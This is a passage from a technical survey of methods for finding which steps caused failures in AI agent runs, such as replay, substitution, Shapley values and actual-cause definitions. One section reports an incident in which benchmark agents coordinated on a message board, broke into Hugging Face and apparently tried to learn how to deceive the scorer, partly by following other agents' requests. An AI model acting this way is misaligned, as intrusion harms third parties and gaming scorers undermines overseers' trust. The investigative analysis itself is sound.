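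Another weakness of the point-of-commitment rule is that its answer can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the support agent, having decided on the refund, doesn't issue it in 10% of reruns of the refund call. With 20 reruns, a bootstrap interval for the call's effect will usually include zero, and the rule selects the earlier decision. With 100, the interval will almost always exclude zero, and the rule selects the call. Requiring a stated minimum effect size would make the answer more stable.

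Shah measured the method's accuracy only on two synthetic processes with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the method identified it. The other tested failures that two steps cause jointly. Shah also shows that the tool selected the right decision in the refund example, but one demonstration doesn't show how often it would succeed on real agents' long runs.

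### Substituting a better action

Redrawing cannot reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the coding agent skipped the tests after 99% of errors, redrawing that decision would raise its success rate by only 0.003, while forcing it to run the tests would raise the rate by 0.30. An investigator can instead replace the action with a better one and let the agent continue. The table compares the methods on the original agent's failed run.

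| Decision in the failed run | Success rate with the same action | With the action redrawn | With the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| skips the documentation | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.744 |
| skips the tests | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Reading the documentation leads to the highest success rate, 0.744, but most of the successful runs would have succeeded without the correction. Subtracting the success rate with the original action gives an effect of 0.152 for reading and 0.30 for testing. A method that only checks whether the corrected run succeeds would favor reading, even though testing has the larger effect.

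Redrawing shows whether the agent did worse at that step than it usually does. If so, trying again may be enough. Substitution shows whether a better choice was available, including one the agent would never make by itself, so it can point to something the agent needs to learn. The result depends on who supplies the better choice. A person or model that has seen the run fail may use information the agent couldn't have had at that step.

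#### Corrections from a model

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three small corrections to each step, using feedback about the failure. It counts a step as responsible if at least one correction leads to success, so a step where one correction works gets the same score as a step where all three do. If the later steps are random, a step can also be counted as responsible by chance. For example, if a run had a 20% chance of recovering without any correction, at least one of three attempts would succeed 49% of the time.

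CausalFlow reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks. The corrected steps could be executed only on the programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted that the corrected run would succeed, so the evidence is closer to transcript reading than to an experiment. On the programming benchmark, a simpler method in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow. CausalFlow made smaller changes, however, which may make its repairs more useful for locating an error.

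*AgenTracer* uses interventions to produce training data. It replays failed runs with correct actions substituted, and also plants faults in runs. It then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting labels, which attributes new failures by reading the transcript. On Who&When, this model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%. FALAT later improved on its accuracy by 8.7 points on the automatically generated systems and 5.2 points on the hand-built ones. *Who&When Pro* objects that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the steps before a planted fault may change too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that nobody has reported how often this happens.

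#### Testing a suspicion

DoVer (Ming Ma and colleagues, 2025) is made for systems in which one agent plans the work and delegates it to others, according to Bonagiri and colleagues. It divides the record of a failed run wherever the planner makes a new plan, and has a model suggest a hypothesis about what went wrong. It then edits the plan or a message at a saved point and resumes the run.

Testing only the suspected steps saves computation, but a wrong first reading of the transcript can leave the real cause untested. If the edited run still fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or the edit was too weak to help. Unlike Shah's method, DoVer needs a system that can save and restore its state partway through a run.

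REFLECT, by Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues (2026), tests a suspected error by adding a repair message to the recorded conversation and rerunning the agent. This shows whether the agent can recover when told about the error, which may differ from what would have happened if it had never made the error.

Lin and colleagues compare the repair with irrelevant messages and with repairs at the wrong step, which helps rule out that any interruption would work. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the repaired runs used a temperature of 0 and the comparison runs used 0.2, so some of the difference could come from sampling. None of these methods comes with a measured replay certificate, so it is also unknown how closely the restored runs match the originals.

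### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis used substitution to test models that diagnose failed runs. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents handle tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and supplies one replacement action. Canale and Soulis then restore the exact state before that step, carry out the replacement and have the original agent continue from there five times. They also run five continuations with the agent's own action and subtract their success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

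The experimenters discard explanatory text from the diagnosing model's action and shorten the rest, so the diagnosing model cannot pass advice to the agent. It can only change the state of the world or give the agent something new to read.

The test used 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each, chosen because the agent usually failed again when given another chance. Of the 13 models tested in October 2026, Grok 4.7 raised the agent's success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised it the least, by 32.3. With so few failures, no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

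When the experimenters picked a step at random and kept the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without subtracting this baseline, a useless diagnosis would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. In another dataset that Canale and Soulis cite, rerunning the agent without guidance repaired only 6.9%, so experimenters have to measure the baseline each time.

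#### One failure and three diagnoses

In one run of 44 steps, the agent had to refund a customer for several late orders and send an email about the compensation. The automatic check found the email missing or incomplete. The diagnosing models chose three different steps as the one that made the agent fail.

| Step | Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
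|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The last column shows the value of the history at each point, estimated from five continuations. The agent recovered in 3 of 5 runs that kept its original refund at step 42, but in only 1 of 5 that also kept its original email at step 43. The refund was evidently correct, since changing it made every continuation fail, and the email is the likely mistake.

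Looking up an order at step 34, nine steps before the apparent mistake, still rescued three runs. In those runs, the agent wrote the email again, and this time it passed the check. With only five continuations per setting, the difference between three successes and none could also be due to chance. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can work at a step other than the one where the failure began, and recommend adding labels for research into why agents fail.

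#### Agreement, repair and prevention

A model can be good at picking the step that other models pick without being good at repairing the run, because picking a step doesn't require working out what the agent should have done there. Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step most common among the other models. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on this measure, with 87% agreement, but eighth on repair.

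Always choosing the last step worked poorly here, though it works well on several labeled benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could choose any step, but by only 28.1 points when it had to choose the last one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also found that the last-step rule fell to near chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by replay.

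In a separate test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement dropped to 30.6 points on the same 62 failures. It tended to step in early and have the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between them, so the drop may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

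The results come from one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The experimenters tried to collect repeatable failures from a stronger agent but found none that met their criteria. Its failures were mostly occasional, and redrawing a step would be more informative for those than for the failures in this benchmark.

### Inferring the motive for an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators wanted to know what caused the agents to do this, and the cause may have acted at many steps in hundreds of runs.

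The Decoder wrote at the time, citing OpenAI, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

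The investigators inferred this from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. Many agents wrote that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. They had found another way to produce the expected answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had not actually set up such a check. For agents with these beliefs, information about the scorer would be more useful than stolen solutions.

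Their actions fit this account. One agent that coordinated much of the work asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the benchmark, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. METR notes that this agent's transcript ends soon afterward, so it may instead have run out of time.

An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, but OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. METR therefore couldn't test those agents' motive by restarting them with different information and observing whether they still joined.

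#### What the records support

The records are good evidence about what the agents were trying to find out. Agents used the messages to assign work and share results, so the messages affected what happened, unlike a justification that an agent writes after deciding. But the blackmail experiments showed that removing a reason from a model's text can have almost no effect on the model's behavior. Agreement among the agents about a reason is also weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't read one another's messages, because they may have copied the reason along with the plan.

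Another possible cause is that the agents treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR reports that the agents recognized the attack was outside their task but were inclined to help other agents. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, but investigating whether this contributed was outside METR's scope. An agent could have had the goal of deceiving the scorer and still have joined the attack only because of another agent's request.

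The analysis is also limited because OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. Tens of thousands of agents ran, and transcripts of those that used the board cannot show why the others did not. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR concludes that impossible tasks contributed to the behavior by driving agents to look for ways to cheat. Comparing how often agents with possible and impossible tasks joined the board would test this conclusion fairly well, as long as OpenAI did not assign tasks based on how the agents were likely to behave.

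The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents on the board. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

A replay experiment could separate the proposed causes. Investigators would restore agents, in a closed copy of the environment, to a point before they joined the attack. They would tell some agents that the scorer checks only the final answer, and hide other agents' requests from a second set. If telling agents about the scorer stopped most of them from joining, their belief about the scorer was necessary for their participation. If only hiding the requests did, the requests mattered more. The test could be run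 on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not apply to the research model that made up most of the original group.

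## Dividing credit among steps and agents that interact

Testing one step at a time works well when a single step decided the outcome, but many failures require two mistakes. Suppose one agent invents a figure in a report it writes, and another approves the report without checking it. The client complains only if both errors occur. When an experimenter redraws either step, that step's agent repeats its error 30% of the time.

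Redrawing the writer's step while keeping the checker's error lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing the checker's step while keeping the writer's invented figure has the same effect. The two effects add up to 1.4, but a failure rate can fall by at most 1. Redrawing both steps leaves a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the two errors together account for 0.91.

### The Shapley value

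In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among members who depend on one another. To apply it to a run, let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in a set S keep their recorded actions and the agents redraw the rest:

v(neither) = 0.09, v(writer) = v(checker) = 0.3, v(both) = 1

Now put the recorded errors back one at a time. If the writer's error comes back before the checker's, it raises the failure rate by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. If it comes back after, it raises the rate by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, which is 0.455. The checker's error gets the same, and the two shares sum to 0.91. For n steps, the formula is

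φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of steps that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before i.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, which Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, restate for intellectual work:

- efficiency: the shares sum to the total
- nullity: a step that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing
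- symmetry: steps that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares
- additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two scores, a step's share is the sum of its shares in each

In the example, efficiency and symmetry alone give each error half of 0.91. Doron-Arad and Mossel find additivity the hardest to defend, because the two scores may depend on each other.

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* includes a Shapley estimator. Each added step doubles the number of sets of steps, so the tool samples random orders of the steps instead of trying every set. Shah tested it on an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps go wrong. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, summing to 0.909 against an exact total of 0.91. The nearly even split is better evidence that the estimator works than the sum is, because the contributions in any order add up to the total on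 average, however the method divides them. The tool's single-step effects were too large on the same process. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so with these probabilities the effects would be 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.7 for the later one.

On real runs, a recorded action may make no sense once an earlier step has changed. For example, an agent's recorded action may correct line 40 of a file when the redrawn earlier step never wrote a line 40. Then v(S) measures the agent's reaction to a history it would not have produced.

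### When either error is enough

Suppose instead that the checker sends the report to the wrong address, and that either this error or the invented figure is enough to make the client complain. Redrawing one step while keeping the other error leaves the failure rate at 1, so neither error seems to matter. Redrawing both lowers it to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Restoring either error then raises the rate by 0.49, and restoring the other as well adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.245.

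A developer can't tell from these shares how many errors to fix. If the experimenter replaces each error with a correct action instead of redrawing it, each step gets exactly one half in both kinds of failure. Yet correcting one error is enough if the failure needed both, and has no effect if either was sufficient. The four values of v(S) distinguish the two cases, and the experimenter has already measured them, so they are worth reporting next to the shares.

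### Actual causes

Lawyers and philosophers more often want a yes or no: was this event a cause of that one? The usual "but for" test, whether the outcome would have happened without the event, clears both errors when either was enough. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the simplified version, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if

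1. X and the outcome both happened,
2. the outcome would not have happened if X had been different while some other variables (possibly none) kept the values they actually had, and
3. no smaller part of X passes this test.

Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that starts after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. Under his definition, if the fire needed both events, each is a cause. If either was enough, only the pair is a cause, and each event is part of that cause. The 2001 definition calls each event a cause in both cases, because it lets the investigator suppose that the other event did not happen. Halpern's version therefore distinguishes failures that needed both events from failures that either event could have produced, while giving each event half the credit does not.

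Holding other variables at their actual values matters when one event prevents another. Suppose two agents can issue a refund. The first issues it by mistake, and the second, which was about to make the same mistake, sees the refund and stops. The mistaken refund has no total effect on the loss, because without it the second agent would have paid. But if we hold the second agent's inaction fixed, the loss does depend on the first agent's refund. This dependence is a controlled direct effect, and it is why the first agent's action counts as the actual cause.

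Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how a fire started (match alone, lightning alone or both) changes the match and the lightning from parts of a cause into causes. For an agent, whoever decides what to log partly determines the choice of variables.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns the verdict into a number, the degree of responsibility. An event's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. After an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before any one vote decided the outcome, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, each winning voter has a degree of 1. The two errors in the report have a degree of 1 each if the failure needed both, and 1/2 each if either was enough. *AUDITA*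 (2026), which describes a system for investigating incidents that involve several agents, uses these degrees and states that they are not shares and need not sum to one. It also counts omissions, such as a halt order that nobody sent, as possible causes.

Unlike the Shapley values, these verdicts don't depend on how often an agent repeats its error. If redrawing reproduced each error 99% of the time, the Shapley shares in the failure that needs both errors would drop from 0.455 to about 0.01, because redrawing would almost never prevent the failure. Halpern's definition puts all chance into background conditions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that Beckers extended this line of work in 2025 to models whose rules are themselves random.

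### Following the order of events

A competing method goes through the run in order and gives each event the change in the value of the history when it happens. In the run where the coding agent skips the documentation, sees an error, skips the tests and fails, the value starts at 0.668 and falls to 0.592, 0.44, 0.20 and finally 0. The changes are −0.076, −0.152, −0.24 and −0.20. They must sum to −0.668, the total change over the run, because each change starts where the previous one ended.

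The changes at the agent's decisions are the advantages of its actions. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment as an imaginary second agent, "nature", whose moves have advantages too. Without discounting of later rewards, their result is

outcome = starting value + advantages of the agent's actions + advantages of nature's moves

They call the agent's part skill and the environment's part luck. If two people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the choice of numbers has no advantage, so the win is all luck. In the coding run, the agent's decisions account for −0.316 and the environment for −0.352.

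"Skill" is a loose word for this, because an advantage only compares an action with the same policy's average. With another policy's values, the same run gets a different division:

| Event | Values of the agent's own policy | Values of an agent that never tests | Values of an agent that reads, then tests only after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting value | 0.668 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| skips the documentation | −0.076 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
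| error appears | −0.152 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| skips the tests | −0.24 | 0 | −0.30 |
| task fails | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

As with redrawing, an agent that never tests gets no blame for skipping the tests, and more of the blame is assigned to the error message. A developer who suspects a bad habit should therefore use the values of a better policy. The sum is correct for any policy's values, whichever policy produced the run, and Pan and Schölkopf use this to learn from another policy's runs without the unstable weights described earlier.

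The Shapley value averages over all possible orders of the events, while the division by time uses only the order in which they happened. For the first three events of the coding run, the Shapley values are −0.045 for skipping the documentation, −0.241 for the error and −0.181 for skipping the tests. Their sum is the same as that of the changes over time, −0.468, but the Shapley value assigns the most blame to the error, while the division by time assigns the most to skipping the tests. Skipping the documentation gets less blame than in the division by time because the error comes before it in half of the orders, and the documentation no longer matters once the error is made.

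If the two decisions are the only candidates and the message is left to chance, their Shapley values are −0.098 and −0.130. These values divide the loss of 0.228 from disabling the agent's cautious component at both steps. Each decision is assigned half of the extra 0.044, the amount by which that loss exceeds the sum of the losses from disabling the component at each step alone.

The division by time violates symmetry. When the complaint needed both errors, it gives the writer 0.21 and the checker 0.7. When either error was enough, it gives the writer all 0.49, because the failure was already certain when the checker made its mistake. This division suits a developer who wants to know when failure became certain, but it would be arbitrary for two agents working at the same time.

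Dividing credit by time is much more practical for long runs because it needs one value per event rather than one per combination of events, and every history it uses really occurred. Estimating the values still takes many reruns. With 100 continuations from each point, the standard error of a change in value is about 0.07, nearly as large as the effect of skipping the documentation.

### Credit assignment in reinforcement learning

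Much of this work comes from reinforcement learning, where a program may receive one reward after many actions and has to work out which ones led to it. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues trained teams of agents with COMA, which compares the team's reward with a baseline in which one agent's action varies. In 2021, Mesnard and colleagues published a method called counterfactual credit assignment. Shah describes redrawing a single step as a special case of both.

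In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue that an action can deserve credit even when its advantage is zero. In their example, an agent's opening action chooses between two branches. The agent's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a coin flip determines it on the luck branch. An agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average on either branch, so the opening action has zero advantage. They think this action deserves some credit when the agent took the skill branch and then chose correctly.

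Their method replaces sets of actions in the recorded run, reuses the recorded randomness wherever the situation is unchanged, and divides the difference with Shapley values. In a version with only two actions, a successful run on the skill branch beats the average by 0.5, of which the opening action gets 0.125 and the last action 0.375. This credit depends on hindsight, because the opening action looks good only because the last one turned out to be right. The method also assumes a separate random draw for each situation, which is one of the three mechanisms that led to different answers about the skipped tests. On small benchmark tasks, a program trained on these shares needed fewer samples than earlier methods, some of which never converged.

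Researchers who train teams of language models often simplify the Shapley calculation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) calls Shapley values principled but says they often take too much computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent at a time, keeps the others' work, and treats the lost reward as an approximate Shapley value. This has the same flaw as redrawing one step at a time, because two indispensable agents would each get full credit and two interchangeable ones would get none. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) does evaluate combinations of agents, but it allows an absent agent to be represented by inaction, a frozen reference model or masked messages. An agent that is better than inaction but worse than the reference model would get credit under the first choice and blame under the second.

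Fair shares of credit can also be bad rewards. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider someone who can reach the same result by several routes. Suppose one route is worth 1, all of it due to a colleague's earlier work, and another is worth only 0.1 but is entirely the person's own. Any rule that satisfies efficiency, nullity and additivity gives the person credit of 0 for the better route and 0.1 for the worse one. They prove that all such rules, including Shapley values and division by time, must ignore the routes not taken. An agent trained on such shares might learn to redo its colleagues' work badly instead of using it.

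### Effects that spread through other agents

Changing one agent's action also changes what other agents do afterward. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this effect from the action's effect on the environment. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one failed case, a different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have had an estimated 0.82 probability of leading to success.

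To find how much of this effect goes through later decisions, they keep the original treatment at step 10 but give the clinician and the AI the later actions they would have taken after the override. That alone raises the chance of success by 0.374. With those later actions in place, the override adds the other 0.446 through the patient's condition. If they had measured that second part with the recorded later actions, the two parts would not generally add up to the total effect, because of the same kind of interaction that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found between attention heads.

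Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. If the clinician could be expected to foresee the patient's response but not the AI's, they would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame.

Across 600 failed treatments, 8,728 alternative actions had an effect of at least 0.8. The effect through the clinician alone plus the effect through the AI alone differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. Shapley values always sum to the joint effect, so they were guaranteed to match it. More informatively, the clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it.

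In their other experiment, a language model told two actors which objects to fetch and deliver in a grid. When the experimenters made one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent it to a different destination. The method credited that actor with all of the effect that passed through agents, and the language model with none, because the language model never acts on the grid directly. A developer looking for a bad planner would learn little from this, since the method credits a planner's influence to whichever agent carries out the plan.

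Triantafyllou and colleagues model the random draws by putting the possible results in a fixed order and assuming that a larger random number never gives an earlier result. Oberst and Sontag criticized this kind of mechanism with their four-result example, and another mechanism could give different shares of credit.

### Shapley values from logs alone

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values with causal discovery, which infers the arrows of a causal graph from patterns of statistical dependence. The method multiplies each agent's Shapley value by the estimated improvement if that agent had performed normally, and uses a causal discovery algorithm to rank the steps.

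On Who&When, the method named the right step in 36.2% of runs from automatically generated systems and 18.2% of runs from hand-built ones. The best of the baselines, all based on GPT-4o, reached 25.5% and 7.0%. FALAT has since exceeded both of the method's scores. The method named the right agent slightly more often than the baselines on hand-built systems (56.8% against 55.2%) but less often on automatically generated ones (48.5% against 54.3%). In a separate test on 50 failed runs, repairs based on its diagnoses raised the success rate from 15.4% to 37.8%, while random repairs raised it to 18.3%.

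The small test set is a serious problem. Ma and colleagues used 80% of the 184 runs in Who&When for training, 10% for validation and 10%, about 18 runs, for testing. Dropping the Shapley values lowered step accuracy on the automatically generated systems by 11.7 points, but only about 13 test runs were of that type, so the drop amounts to one or two runs. The repair test used 50 runs, so at least 30 of them must have come from the data used for training or validation.

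The causal reasoning is also doubtful. Ma and colleagues reverse the arrows they find in the log because, they say, causes run opposite to the flow of data. But in their own example, an agent fails after receiving incomplete data from another agent, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data. Reversing the arrows raised step accuracy by 8.1 points, perhaps because it helps the program search backward from a failure, but the reversed graph does not describe what an intervention would do.

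Multiplying the Shapley values by another quantity also produces scores that no longer sum to the total effect, so the four conditions no longer justify them. Because the method works from logs, it never runs the combinations of agents that a Shapley value compares. It has to estimate their results with a fitted model, which depends on the same assumptions as any other estimate from logs.
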